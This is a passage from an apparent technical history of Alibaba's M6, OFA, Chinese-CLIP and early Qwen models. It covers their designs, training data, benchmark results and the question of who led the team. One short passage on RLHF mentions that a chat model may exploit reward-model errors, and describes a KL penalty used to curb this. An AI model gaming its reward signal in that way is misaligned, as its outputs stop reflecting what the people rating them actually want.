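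At similar computation per token, log perplexity fell as the team scaled the model from 100 billion to 250 billion and then a trillion parameters. With prototyping, the trillion-parameter model learned about five times faster. According to a footnote, the team trained the model with prototyping for only 30,000 steps because computing power was limited and the hardware was unstable. The fivefold figure therefore applies to early training. The team reported no tests of the trillion-parameter model on actual tasks.

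### M6-10T: one layer copied 48 times

Ten trillion parameters take up 20 TB at two bytes each, before any gradients, while 512 V100 GPUs with 32 GB each hold about 16 TB. Parameters can be kept in the computers' main memory and moved to the GPUs as needed, but the transfers are slow. *M6-10T* (Lin, Yang et al., October 2021) presented a way to avoid most of that delay for part of the training. Lin was listed first and shared equal credit with Yang.

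They called the method "Pseudo-to-Real". In the first stage, all 48 layers of the model share one set of parameters. A token still passes through 48 layers of calculation, but the machines store only one layer's worth of parameters, about 209 billion instead of 10 trillion. In the second stage, the program copies that layer into all 48 positions, and training then changes each copy separately. The copying itself doesn't change the model's output, so the model keeps what it learned in the first stage.

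Sharing limits what the model can eventually learn, so the first stage shouldn't run too long. To decide when to end it, the team paused at intervals, separated the layers and trained briefly, perhaps for 30 minutes. They then went back and trained the shared version for the same time. They switched once the separated version improved faster.

The best evidence for the method comes from a much smaller model with 36 layers and 1.4 billion parameters, trained on English books and Wikipedia. The first three rows of the table show runs with the same training time. Lower perplexity is better on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and higher ROUGE-2 is better on Gigaword, a set of news summaries.

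| Model and training | Perplexity, WikiText-103 | ROUGE-2, Gigaword |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion, layers shared throughout | 56.79 | 17.9 |
| 1.4 billion, layers separate throughout | 26.80 | 18.2 |
| 1.4 billion, shared then separate | 23.60 | 18.3 |
| 1.4 billion, shared then separate, trained longer | 16.52 | 19.2 |
| 350 million, ordinary M6 | 16.59 | 20.1 |

Sharing first and separating later gave clearly better predictions for the same training time, and summaries of about the same quality. In the last two rows, the 1.4-billion-parameter model barely matched a model a quarter of its size on perplexity, even with longer training, and wrote worse summaries. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the summary result and leave the question of how to fine-tune large models to later work.

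For the second stage of the 10-trillion-parameter model, the team still needed main memory, but they reduced the slowdown by moving only some of the layers out of the GPUs, a method they call granular offloading. In a trial with a 78-billion-parameter model on eight V100s, each step took 89 seconds when they moved all the layers and 45 seconds when they moved half.

The full model trained for around ten days. The first stage used shared layers and ran on 256 GPUs at 14 seconds a step, and the second used separate layers and ran on 512 GPUs at about 180 seconds a step. The run had 15,000 steps. If those steps filled the ten days, the first stage took roughly 11,000 of them in under two days, leaving only about 4,000 for the model with all 10 trillion parameters.

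For comparison, the team trained the same model from scratch for three days and completed 1,300 steps. The two-stage version had a much lower log perplexity after the same training time. It also learned more from each sample than the trillion-parameter M6-T. The paper shows both results as curves without final figures, and it reports no tests on tasks at this size. Lin and colleagues say that whether the lower perplexity leads to better performance remains open.

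### What ten trillion parameters bought

Alibaba's announcement in November was less cautious. Huanqiu's *达达摩院公布多模态大模型M6最新进展 参数已达到10万亿* reported the company's claims that M6 was the world's largest pretrained AI model, that it had reached a "usable" level, and that it needed 1% of the energy of GPT-3 for the same number of parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was dense, using all 175 billion parameters on every token. A per-parameter comparison therefore favors any mixture-of-experts model, which leaves most of its parameters unused on each token. The next spring, Lin, Zhou and Yang (2022) wrote in a Chinese-language overview, *超大规模多模态预训练模型M6的关键技术突破及产业应用*, that Alibaba had deployed M6 in several settings and opened a platform for outside users. That supports the claim that the M6 family was useful, but it doesn't show that the largest version was better than the smaller ones.

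Each layer of M6-10T had 10,240 experts in 80 groups, and each expert had about 20 million parameters. A token could use at most one expert from each group, or 80 per layer. That comes to about 79 billion parameters across the model, less than 1% of the total. The paper doesn't give the expert capacity, so the true figure may be much lower. With M6-T's fixed capacity and margin, a token would get little more than one expert per layer on average and use about 1.4 billion parameters. Measured by computation per token, M6-10T was therefore less than half the size of GPT-3, and perhaps closer to a small model.

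Other very sparse models had trouble around the same time. Fedus and colleagues describe Google's Switch Transformer, which had 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts per layer but did about as much computation per token as a dense model with 2 billion parameters. It learned quickly in pretraining, then did poorly when Google trained it further on reasoning tasks. The version that did best after further training had only 128 experts and used far more computation per token. Google also found that gains shrank beyond about 256 experts. By 2022 the strongest models of this kind used fewer, larger experts, with no more than 64 per layer. M6-10T had 160 times as many, and its developers had lower training loss but no test results to support the choice.

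M6-10T also had very little training data for its size. At the stated batch of eight samples per GPU, 15,000 steps on 512 GPUs come to about 61 million samples. If each had 528 tokens, the maximum length in the dense M6, the model trained on some 32 billion tokens. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study showed that developers should increase data and model size much more evenly than they had been doing. Its 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. M6-10T had about 0.003 tokens per parameter, or about 0.4 if we count only the parameters that each token could use, on the high estimate of 79 billion.

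The dense 10-billion M6 had the same problem in a milder form. Its text training came to at most 14 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter, so the team's suspicion about its idiom score was probably right. The team could not have known the Chinchilla result in 2021, when the best-known scaling study gave more weight to model size than to data. But the conference paper already showed that the large model improved with more samples. The team planned to add data, but then spent most of the year's effort on adding parameters.

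The Chinchilla study covered dense models, and researchers still disagree about how to count size in a mixture of experts. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives an upper limit on a model's error whose main terms depend on the parameters active for each token. The number of experts enters mainly through a logarithmic term, which reflects the difficulty of learning where to send tokens. By this analysis, most of the 10 trillion parameters should have done very little to reduce the model's error. But the limit describes only the worst case, and experimental results are more favorable to sparse models. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), making models sparser raised the best total number of parameters, lowered the best number of active ones, and reduced the achievable loss at every computing budget tested.

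That result supports the general direction of M6, but not necessarily 10,240 experts. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) finds that models can be too sparse as well as too dense, and that about seven active experts works best in typical settings. Its tests stopped at 9 billion parameters and 256 experts, so applying its findings to M6-10T extrapolates far beyond them. Still, the later evidence favours a moderate number of experts and far more data. Alibaba chose a good design but then put too much of its limited computing time into making it larger.

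Parameter counts were appealing because they were easy to compare. *Trends in China's LLMs*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, uses them as a rough proxy for performance and lists BaGuaLu, a mixture of experts with 14.5 trillion parameters. According to The Decoder, Alibaba was also one of the institutions behind BaGuaLu. The proxy has some value for dense models trained on similar amounts of data, but almost none for M6-10T. Lin and his colleagues did show that about 500 older GPUs could hold and train a model of that size, and that starting with shared layers made early training much faster.

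## OFA and Chinese-CLIP, 2022

Four months after M6-10T, the same group at Alibaba published *OFA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022). Its largest version was a dense model with 930 million parameters, about one ten-thousandth the size of M6-10T. OFA stands for "One For All", and its developers wanted a single network, trained in a single way, to handle as many kinds of task as possible. They counted it as part of the M6 series, but they reported results on about fifteen tests, while the M6-10T paper reported none. Lin is fourth of the ten authors, with no note of equal credit this time, so it is hard to tell from the paper how much of the work was his.

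### Every task as a sequence

Earlier image-and-text models usually needed a new part for each task. To answer questions about photographs, for example, developers added an output layer with one score for each permitted answer and trained it from arbitrary values. OFA has no such parts. In every task the model reads a sequence, which may include an image, and writes another. An instruction in ordinary words tells it what to do. Wang and colleagues pretrained it on eight tasks:

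| Task | Instruction | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Caption a picture | "What does the image describe?" | Words |
| Answer a question | The question itself | Words |
| Match picture and caption | "Does the image describe" the caption? | Yes or no |
| Locate something | "Which region does the text" describe? | A position |
| Describe a region | "What does the region describe?" and a position | Words |
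| Detect objects | "What are the objects in the image?" | Positions and names |
| Fill in a picture | "What is the image in the middle part?" | Part of a picture |
| Repair damaged text | Restore the full text | Words |

The model therefore has to output pictures and positions as well as words, so its vocabulary contains tokens for all three. The text tokens are word pieces. For pictures, a separate network called VQGAN divides a 256-by-256-pixel image into a 16-by-16 grid and replaces each square with a code from a fixed list of visual patterns. This produces 256 codes, which VQGAN can turn back into an image. M6 had generated product photographs in a similar way.

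Position tokens were new to the series. Suppose a photograph measures 480 by 480 pixels and a lamp fills a box that runs from 120 to 300 pixels across and from 96 to 408 pixels down. If the program divides each side into 1,000 steps, a pixel position p becomes 1,000 × p / 480, rounded to a whole number. The box's top left corner is then (250, 200) and its bottom right corner is (625, 850). When asked which region "resin lamp" describes, the model should write four tokens: 250, 200, 625, 850. Each step is about half a pixel wide, so rounding loses almost no precision. When the model is asked to describe a region instead, the instruction includes the same four tokens.

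Training uses one loss for everything:

L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x, s)

Here x is the input, s the instruction and y the correct output. If the model gives the four position tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.08 and the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. This simple loss does not account for how close a wrong position is to the right one. When the right token is 250, the model gets no more credit for 251 than for 900, although 251 is nearly perfect. It has to learn from examples that neighbouring numbers mark neighbouring places.

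OFA uses the codes only for pictures it generates. As in M6, a ResNet turns each square of an input picture, here 16 by 16 pixels, into a vector and is trained together with the rest of OFA. The original M6 had only 16 vectors for a whole picture. At 480 by 480 pixels, OFA has 900, so it can pick up much smaller details.

In tasks with a fixed set of answers, a model that writes freely could still produce an answer outside the set. Wang and colleagues prevented this by allowing only tokens that could continue a permitted answer. If the answers are "blue sky", "blue ocean" and "green", the only choices after "blue" are "sky" and "ocean". This raised scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points. In the main test of questions about photographs, OFA was therefore choosing from the 3,129 most frequent answers, much as its rivals did.

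### Results against larger data sets

Wang and colleagues built five versions of OFA, with 33, 93, 182, 472 and 930 million parameters. They trained the models on about 20 million public image-text pairs, 36 million pictures without captions, 3 million pictures with labelled objects, and 140 GB of English text. Google's SimVLM had used 1.8 billion image-text pairs and Microsoft's Florence 900 million.

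The table gives results after further training on each task. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches several written by people, with more weight on distinctive phrases. The image-classification score is for the 472-million-parameter version.

| Test | OFA | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about photographs, VQA v2 (% correct) | 82.0 | Florence, 80.4 |
| Captions, COCO (CIDEr) | 145.3 | SimVLM, 143.3 |
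| Locating a described object, RefCOCO test A (% correct) | 94.0 | UNICORN, 90.4 |
| News summaries, Gigaword (ROUGE-2) | 20.7 | UNIMO, 20.4 |
| Whether one sentence implies another, MNLI (% correct) | 90.2 | DeBERTa, 91.1 |
| Image classification, ImageNet (% correct) | 85.6 | BEiT, 86.3 |

These are strong results for so little paired data, though the comparison of data sizes somewhat overstates OFA's efficiency. About 6 million of its pairs were questions with answers or descriptions of marked regions, many from the same collections as the tests. The team removed the test images, but OFA had already been trained on the same tasks with similar material, while SimVLM had been trained mostly on noisy web pairs.

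Two of the paper's other results call for more caution. OFA scored 91.2% on visual entailment, the task of judging whether a picture supports a statement, against 86.3% for SimVLM. Models normally get the picture instead of a written description of the scene, but Wang and colleagues gave OFA both. That probably explains why even the 33-million-parameter version reached 85.2%.

OFA's generated pictures scored 10.5 on FID, which measures how far they differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. GLIDE, a 3.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, did worse, at 12.2. But OFA had trained on captions and photographs from COCO, the test collection, and GLIDE had not. The team also had OFA draw 24 pictures for each caption and used another model to pick the best.

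The text results are more convincing. Unlike InterBERT, OFA had no separate stacks to protect its language ability, yet it equalled RoBERTa, a well-known text-only model, on MNLI. SimVLM scored lower, at 83.4%. OFA probably did well because it started from a trained text model and its training data included plain text throughout.

### Tasks it had not practised

Almost all the scores above come from separate copies of OFA, each trained further for one test. They show that the same design suits many tasks, which is less than the name "One For All" implies. A truly general model would follow unfamiliar instructions without further training.

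Wang and colleagues tried this with questions about a marked part of a picture. Asked for the colour of the car at positions 301, 495, 501 and 596, OFA answered "tan". In another example, it correctly called a car gray. The answers are encouraging because the task combines two skills from pretraining, answering questions and describing regions. But the paper gives only examples, with no score.

OFA's reported scores without further training are poor. On visual entailment, which has three possible answers, the 182-million-parameter model was right 49% of the time, compared with 89% after further training. Its accuracy stayed below 60% on tasks that compare two sentences, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of such pairs in pretraining. They also found that small changes to an instruction could change the results drastically. OFA had learned a set of fixed phrases much better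 than it had learned to follow instructions in general.

### When kinds of data compete

OFA's premise was that training on one task or kind of data would improve performance on others. To test this, the team pretrained the 182-million-parameter version for 250,000 steps, leaving out one group of tasks at a time.

| Pretraining | Captions (CIDEr) | Questions (%) | ImageNet (%) | Generated images (FID, lower is better) |
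|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 135.6 | 76.0 | 82.2 | 20.8 |
| Without text repair | 134.8 | 75.6 | 83.2 | 20.3 |
| Without picture filling | 136.3 | 76.3 | 81.8 | 23.2 |
| Without object detection | 133.3 | 75.4 | 81.4 | 20.9 |
| Without locating and describing regions | 134.2 | 75.5 | 82.0 | 21.2 |

Training on tasks that involve positions in a picture helped almost everywhere, presumably because it links particular words to particular parts of the picture. Training the model to fill in missing parts of pictures improved the images it generated but made its captions and answers slightly worse, and training on text lowered image classification by a full point. Most of these differences are small, and the paper reports no repeated runs, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single number.

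*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a theoretical paper from the following month, explains how such a conflict can arise. Yu Huang of Tsinghua University was the first of its five authors, and Lin was the second. The paper starts from a puzzling finding that a network trained on two kinds of data together sometimes does worse than one trained on the better kind alone, even though the first has more information.

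They studied a simple case. One small network processes the picture, another processes the text, and the program adds their outputs to choose a category. For each category, both networks begin with some faint, accidental sensitivity to the relevant feature. Early in training, this sensitivity Γ grows roughly as

Γ(next) = Γ + ηA Γ^(q−1)

where η is the learning rate, A is a factor of roughly constant size, and q is at least 3. With q = 3, growth depends on the square of the current value, so a feature that starts out 1.2 times as strong grows 1.44 times as fast. The lead widens until one kind of data accounts for the training examples almost perfectly. Little error is then left to correct, and the other network stops learning about that category.

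Huang and colleagues proved what this does to accuracy. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the shares of cases in which the text alone, or the picture alone, is too weak to identify the category. A network trained only on text has an error of about μ₁. The joint network has an error of about

p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that text or pictures win the competition, and add up to nearly 1. If text fails in 4% of cases, pictures fail in 10%, and text wins 70% of the time, the joint error is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10, or 5.8%. That is worse than the 4% from text alone. A model that made full use of both would fail only when both were weak.

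The experiment used about 600,000 products from an internal Alibaba data set, each with a photograph and a title. The better single-input model outperformed the joint one. When the team tested the image half of the joint model separately, its accuracy fell to zero in some categories, such as "fabric". Lin probably contributed more to the experiment than to the proof, since the data and hardware match Alibaba's work and the theory matches Huang's, but the paper doesn't specify individual contributions.

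The proof does not apply directly to OFA. It covers networks that process each kind of data separately and combine the results at the end, whereas OFA lets words and image patches attend to one another at every layer. Pretraining also matters, because a network that already extracts useful features doesn't depend on an accidental head start. But the proof undermines the assumption that adding another kind of data can only help, and OFA's own tests showed a milder version of the problem.

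### One model for 17 tasks

By December the group had measured how much performance was lost when a single copy of the model handled every task. *OFASys* (Bai, Men and colleagues, 2022), on which Lin is sixteenth of 18 authors, was a software system for building such models. A developer could define a task in one line, such as an image slot followed by the question "what does the image describe?", an arrow, and a text slot for the answer. The system chose the right processing for each slot. It came with 23 example tasks and could handle speech, video, tables and human movement as well as text and pictures.

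Bai and colleagues trained one model on 17 tasks and compared it on 15 of them with specialist models, each with 186 million parameters and further trained on a single task. The first version had 270 million parameters and reached 91% of the specialists' performance on average. The second was a mixture of experts that gave each type of data its own feed-forward networks inside the shared Transformer, so the type of data, rather than a learned router, selected the expert. It had 455 million parameters, 16% of the specialists' combined total, and reached 95%.

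The losses behind these averages varied by task. News summaries were about as good as before, but accuracy on questions about photographs fell from 77.3% to 68.2% in the first general model and recovered only to 71.7% in the second. ImageNet accuracy fell from 83.3% to 72.6%, then rose to 79.0%. Separate networks for each kind of data should reduce competition between them, so some recovery was expected. But the second model was also much larger, and the comparison can't show how much of the recovery came from each change.

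### Reading text in pictures

Lin is the first of seven authors on a more practical follow-up, *Transferring General Multimodal Pretrained Models to Text Recognition* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2022). InterBERT had largely missed the writing on labels. Text-recognition systems usually needed huge collections of annotated or artificial text images. Lin and colleagues instead used a Chinese version of OFA, pretrained on ordinary pictures with captions, and treated reading as captioning, so the correct "caption" for a picture of a shop sign is the text on the sign.

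Lines of text are long and thin, but OFA was trained on square images. The program therefore shrank each line, keeping its proportions, and added a border to make a square with the text at a random position. This raised average accuracy from 81.0% to 82.1% in a test with the smaller model.

On a Chinese benchmark that counts an answer only if every character is right, the full method averaged 86.0% with the smaller model and 86.3% with the larger, compared with 82.6% for MaskOCR, the best earlier system. Most of the gain came from street scenes and web images. The larger model scored 83.7% on street scenes, where MaskOCR scored 76.2%, but was slightly behind on printed documents, with 99.2% to MaskOCR's 99.4%. This fits the explanation that the pretraining photographs contained many signs but few scanned pages.

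Training on all four kinds of text image together beat training on each separately in every case, so closely related tasks did help one another here. Lin and colleagues also built a complete text-reading program. They considered it competitive with a commercial service but supported this only with examples. They acknowledged that the model was expensive to run. According to the project page of OFA-Sys, the group's name on GitHub, the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted the paper for publication in May 2023.

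### Chinese-CLIP: learning by comparison

OFA can judge whether a caption fits a picture, but it has to process the two together, so searching a million photographs would take a million runs per query. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, avoids this by using two separate networks, called encoders, to turn pictures and text into vectors. A shop can encode all its photographs once, store the vectors, and compare each new query's vector with them by simple multiplication.

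CLIP had learned from English, and machine-translating Chinese queries worked badly on pictures from Chinese shopping sites. *Chinese CLIP* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2022), published in November, kept CLIP's design and trained it on Chinese data. Lin is third of the seven authors. The upload history of the smallest model, OFA-Sys' *chinese-clip-rn50* (2022), also shows that Lin's account added the parameters and edited the description on 9 November.

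The method is called contrastive training. The program takes N matching pairs and calculates the similarity sᵢⱼ between every picture i and every text j. Training raises the similarities of the true pairs and lowers all the others. CLIP's loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first logarithm measures how well the model picks the right text for picture i, and the second measures how well it picks the right picture for text i. The temperature τ has the same role as in Lin's 2018 translation system, and the model learns its value. The table shows the calculation for three pairs with τ = 0.1, with the true pairs on the diagonal.

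| | "Resin lamp" | "Oak desk" | "Red shoes" | Probability of the right text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the lamp | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 87% |
| Photo of the desk | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 84% |
| Photo of the shoes | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 67% |
| Probability of the right photo | 94% | 67% | 79% | |

In the first row, dividing by τ gives 5, 3 and 1, which softmax turns into 87%, 12% and 2%. The loss is the average of −ln over the six probabilities in the margins, or about 0.24. Random guessing would give ln 3, about 1.10. The shoes contribute most to the loss in the rows, so training pushes that photograph hardest toward its own text and away from "oak desk". Nobody has to label wrong pairs, because every other text in the batch serves as a wrong match. Larger batches make the comparison harder, and Chinese-CLIP used batches of up to 32,768 pairs.

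### Two stages of training

Yang and colleagues collected about 200 million image-text pairs. About 108 million came from the Chinese part of LAION-5B, a web collection, and 72 million from Wukong; both datasets are public. They added translated English data and about 20 million pairs from Alibaba. They removed LAION pairs that an existing multilingual model scored as poor matches. They also dropped captions with fewer than 5 or more than 50 characters.

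Chinese-CLIP's image encoder started from an English CLIP, and its text encoder started from a Chinese version of RoBERTa. Each already worked well on its own kind of data, but the image and text vectors were unrelated.

In the first stage, the team froze the image encoder and trained only the text encoder to place each caption near the existing vector for its picture. Training both from the start could have damaged the image encoder's existing abilities, because a text encoder not yet matched to it would have caused large early corrections. Freezing also saved memory, so the 406-million-parameter model could train on 32,768 pairs at a time in this stage, compared with only 4,608 once both encoders were training.

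English CLIP was trained on few pictures from Chinese websites, and its image encoder couldn't adapt to them while frozen. When the first stage stopped improving the model, the team unfroze the image encoder and trained it together with the text encoder at a lower learning rate. Training the largest model took six days in total on 184 A100 GPUs.

To check the method, Yang and colleagues trained the 188-million-parameter version in other ways. Starting both encoders from random values gave much worse results. Unfreezing the image encoder in the second stage raised the scores in every retrieval test. The first stage, which keeps that encoder frozen, helped a good deal on two datasets whose captions are translated from English, but on MUGE, a Chinese shopping dataset, skipping it and training both encoders from the start did slightly better. This is probably because freezing preserves what CLIP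 learned from Western web photographs, which helps when the test pictures are similar but has little value for Chinese product photographs.

### Retrieval, classification and a failure with "no"

The five Chinese-CLIP models ranged from 77 to 958 million parameters. The table shows the percentage of texts for which a model ranked the right picture first, before and after further training on each collection. It includes the large versions of the main Chinese rivals, R2D2 and Huawei's Wukong.

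| Model | MUGE, before | MUGE, after | Flickr30K-CN, before | Flickr30K-CN, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wukong | 42.7 | 52.7 | 51.7 | 77.4 |
| R2D2 | 49.5 | 60.1 | 60.9 | 84.4 |
| Chinese-CLIP, 188 million | 52.1 | 58.4 | 62.7 | 79.1 |
| Chinese-CLIP, 406 million | 56.3 | 63.3 | 68.0 | 82.7 |
| Chinese-CLIP, 958 million | 63.0 | 68.9 | 71.2 | 83.8 |

Without further training, even the 188-million-parameter Chinese-CLIP model beat both rivals. After further training, the larger versions mostly kept their advantage on shopping data, but R2D2 caught up on Flickr30K-CN. R2D2 also re-ranks its candidates after the search, which takes more computation per query. Chinese-CLIP's strong scores on a third collection, COCO-CN, are weaker evidence because its pretraining data included machine-translated COCO captions.

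The same model can classify pictures without training in classification. It turns each label into a short caption, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption most similar to the picture. Chinese-CLIP was right 59.6% of the time on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, compared with 55.0% for Wukong and 76.2% for English CLIP, which used the original English labels. But on the ten everyday categories of CIFAR-10, Chinese-CLIP scored 96.0% and CLIP 94.9%. Translation is probably part of the problem with specialised categories, since many of their names have no familiar Chinese form. Aircraft types were especially hard, and the team had to search the web for their Chinese names.

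Yang and colleagues also found that the model could not handle negation. In one test, the model chooses among four answers about how far away a car is, the last of which is that there is no car. Accuracy fell from 49.9% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing, when the label for that last answer was changed from "others" to "no cars". Captions rarely mention what is missing from a picture, so training on them does little to teach the model the difference between "no cars" and "cars". Because this weakness comes from the method and its data, more image-text pairs of the same kind would not necessarily fix it.

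### What remained in use

Chinese-CLIP has lasted better than OFA as a tool. The software index Ecosyste.ms recorded 4,334 stars (user bookmarks) for its GitHub page in September 2024, and 2,491 for OFA's in April 2025. In mid-2026 the model was still in the documentation of two software libraries, MMPretrain (*Chinese CLIP*) and PaddleNLP (*chinese-clip-vit-huge-patch14*), so developers could still get it easily, but there are no good figures for how many use it. A small model that can search Chinese pictures with little computing power is useful in practice, even if larger models can do more.

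Large language models with an image encoder attached replaced both designs for general work with images. DeepMind's Flamingo took this approach in 2022, and Bai and colleagues already listed it among OFASys's rivals. Flamingo's developers kept a trained language model's parameters fixed and added layers that let it use vectors from an image encoder. The language model already has knowledge and can follow unfamiliar requests, so training mainly has to teach it to use the images. OFA, with under a billion parameters and a short list of instructions, was weakest at following unfamiliar requests. Chinese-CLIP could score how well an image and a text matched but could not write an answer.

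Contrastive training remained a common way to prepare the image encoder, and the newer models still write positions as numbers in a sequence. Alibaba adopted the new design in 2023 with Qwen-VL. The OFA-Sys GitHub page now directs visitors to Qwen for the group's later work.

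## The first Qwen models and the change of leadership, 2023 to 2024

Alibaba introduced Qwen in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The name comes from Qianwen, Chinese for "thousands of prompts". Many people from M6 and OFA, including An Yang, Rui Men and Jinze Bai, worked on the new models. This time they built a language model first, then attached an image encoder to it.

### Who led the team

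Press accounts disagree about when Lin took charge. Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) dates his appointment as head of the Qwen project to 2022, but only in an AI-generated timeline. Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, a translation of 36Kr's report, also gives 2022 and adds that Lin took over after Zhou Chang, the former head of Qwen's technology, had left. Lahiri (2026) writes in *Alibaba Shock* that Lin did not join the Qwen team until April 2023.

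Zhou Chang almost certainly didn't leave Alibaba in 2022. Former Alibaba staff quoted in the same 36Kr report credit both Zhou Chang and Lin with the company's push for open models in 2023. Caixin reports that Zhou Chang moved to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in 2024, and that Alibaba began arbitration over a non-compete agreement.

The papers also support 2024 as the year of the change. Zhou Chang was the last author on Chinese-CLIP, OFASys and the text-recognition paper in late 2022. The Qwen-VL paper of August 2023 marks Zhou Chang's name with a dagger, the usual sign for a corresponding author, and the contact address in the first Qwen report, a month later, also appears to be Zhou Chang's. According to dblp, the author list of Qwen2-Audio, a model for sound from July 2024, ends with Lin, Zhou Chang and Zhou Jingren. On Qwen2-VL, in September, Lin is last, after both. Zhou Chang is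 not listed on that month's Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder reports. Lin is one of three corresponding authors on the Math report and the last author on the Coder report.

Zhou Chang probably directed the technical work until about the summer of 2024, with Lin as a senior member of the team, and Lin took over between July and September. The change is clear enough, although author lists can lag behind events and Zhou Chang's name appears on a preprint with Lin as late as May 2025. Caixin's date of 2022 may refer to a narrower post that Lin held under Zhou Chang.

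### The first language models

*Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) described dense models with 1.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The largest was about one seven-hundredth the size of M6-10T, but the team trained it on 3 trillion tokens, roughly 90 times as many as M6-10T probably had. That is over 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the ratio that the Chinchilla study found best for a fixed amount of training compute. A smaller model trained for longer needs more compute to reach the same quality, but less to run, which matters when many people will use it.

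The text came from web pages, encyclopaedias, books and code, mostly in English and Chinese. The team removed duplicates and near-duplicates, and used several models to score the rest for quality and offensive content. They also added instructions with worked answers to the pretraining data, and deleted any that shared 13 or more consecutive tokens with the tests in the report. They don't describe a similar check for the far larger body of web text, which could also contain copies of test problems.

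The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, used byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair. Bai and colleagues started from an open vocabulary used with OpenAI's models, added common Chinese characters and words, and reached about 152,000 tokens. They split numbers into digits, so 408 became 4, 0 and 8. In most languages, Qwen needed fewer tokens for the same text than Llama, Meta's open model family, which made Qwen cheaper to run.

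A large vocabulary takes up memory. The 7-billion-parameter model stored 4,096 numbers for each token, so its table of token vectors had about 620 million parameters. A second table of the same size turned the model's output back into tokens. The team found that separate tables worked better than using one for both jobs, as some developers do.

The rest of the design followed Llama, with small changes. It encoded word order with rotary position embedding, which treats each query and key as a set of points on a plane and rotates every point by an angle that grows with the token's position. If a point turns by 10 degrees per token, the rotations of a query at position 8 and a key at position 5 differ by 30 degrees, as do those of a query at 108 and a key at 105. Their product therefore depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where they are in the text.

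The feed-forward network in each layer had the form

FFN(x) = W₃ (swish(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x)

where swish(z) = z σ(z), applied to each number. As in the filter from Lin's 2018 summarization paper, one set of numbers controls how much of another gets through. An ordinary feed-forward network has two tables of parameters and this one has three. To keep the total the same, the team made the inner layer 8/3 times as long as the token's vector instead of the usual 4 times, since 3 × 8/3 = 2 × 4.

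The models trained on passages of 2,048 tokens and failed on longer ones, where the rotations reached angles that had never occurred in training. Bai and colleagues fixed this without further training by combining three changes:

- They slowed the slowest rotations, so that distant tokens stayed within the familiar range of angles.
- They rescaled the attention scores as the text grew, to keep the weights about as concentrated as before. Lin's 2018 attention temperature was an earlier way of adjusting the same thing.
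- They limited how far back each layer could attend, with shorter limits in the lower layers.

The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on academic papers, where lower is better.

| Length of text in tokens | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.78 | 39.35 | 469.81 | 2,645.09 |
| With all three changes | 3.78 | 3.58 | 3.49 | 4.32 |

Low perplexity on a long text doesn't prove that a model can find and use a fact from the text's beginning, but the original model could not process such texts.

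In the main tests, the 14-billion-parameter model beat every open model of similar size in the comparison. It also beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on three of the seven tests. The table shows five of the seven, all scored as a percentage correct.

| Test | Qwen, 14 billion | Baichuan2, 13 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion | Llama 2, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 66.3 | 59.5 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
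| C-Eval, Chinese exam questions | 72.1 | 59.0 | 41.4 | 50.1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 61.3 | 52.8 | 29.6 | 63.3 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 24.8 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| HumanEval, programming | 32.3 | 17.1 | 18.9 | 29.9 |

The team used the rivals' best scores from official reports and a public leaderboard, so the comparison was probably fair to them. Qwen's lead was largest in Chinese and in competition mathematics. The Chinese result is expected given its training data. The mathematics result needs more caution, because later tests found copies of MATH problems in the training data of newer Qwen models.

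### From text prediction to chat

To make a chat model, the team first trained Qwen on conversations that people had written or annotated, with markers to separate the user's words from the assistant's. Only the assistant's words counted toward the loss, so the model learned to write only the assistant's side of a conversation.

The second stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback. A chat answer usually has no checkable result, so the team trained a reward model, a copy of Qwen that outputs a single score. They trained it on pairs of answers to the same request, with a human judgment of which was better. To cover a wide range of requests, the team sorted them with about 6,600 tags. On new pairs of Qwen's own answers, the reward model matched the human choice 74.8% of the time, up from 62.7% before the final round of human-labelled data.

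To keep the chat model from exploiting such errors, the training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. In its usual form, the model maximizes

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where r is the reward for answer y to request x, π is the probability the model now gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability before reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.04. If an answer has become 150 times as probable as it was, the penalty is 0.04 × ln 150, or 0.2.

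Three annotators ranked answers to 300 Chinese requests. They preferred the Qwen chat model trained with reinforcement learning to the one trained without it, but preferred GPT-4 to both. The 14-billion-parameter chat model scored 71.7% on the C-Eval benchmark, slightly above GPT-4's 69.9%, but only 43.9% on the HumanEval benchmark, where GPT-4 scored 86.6%.

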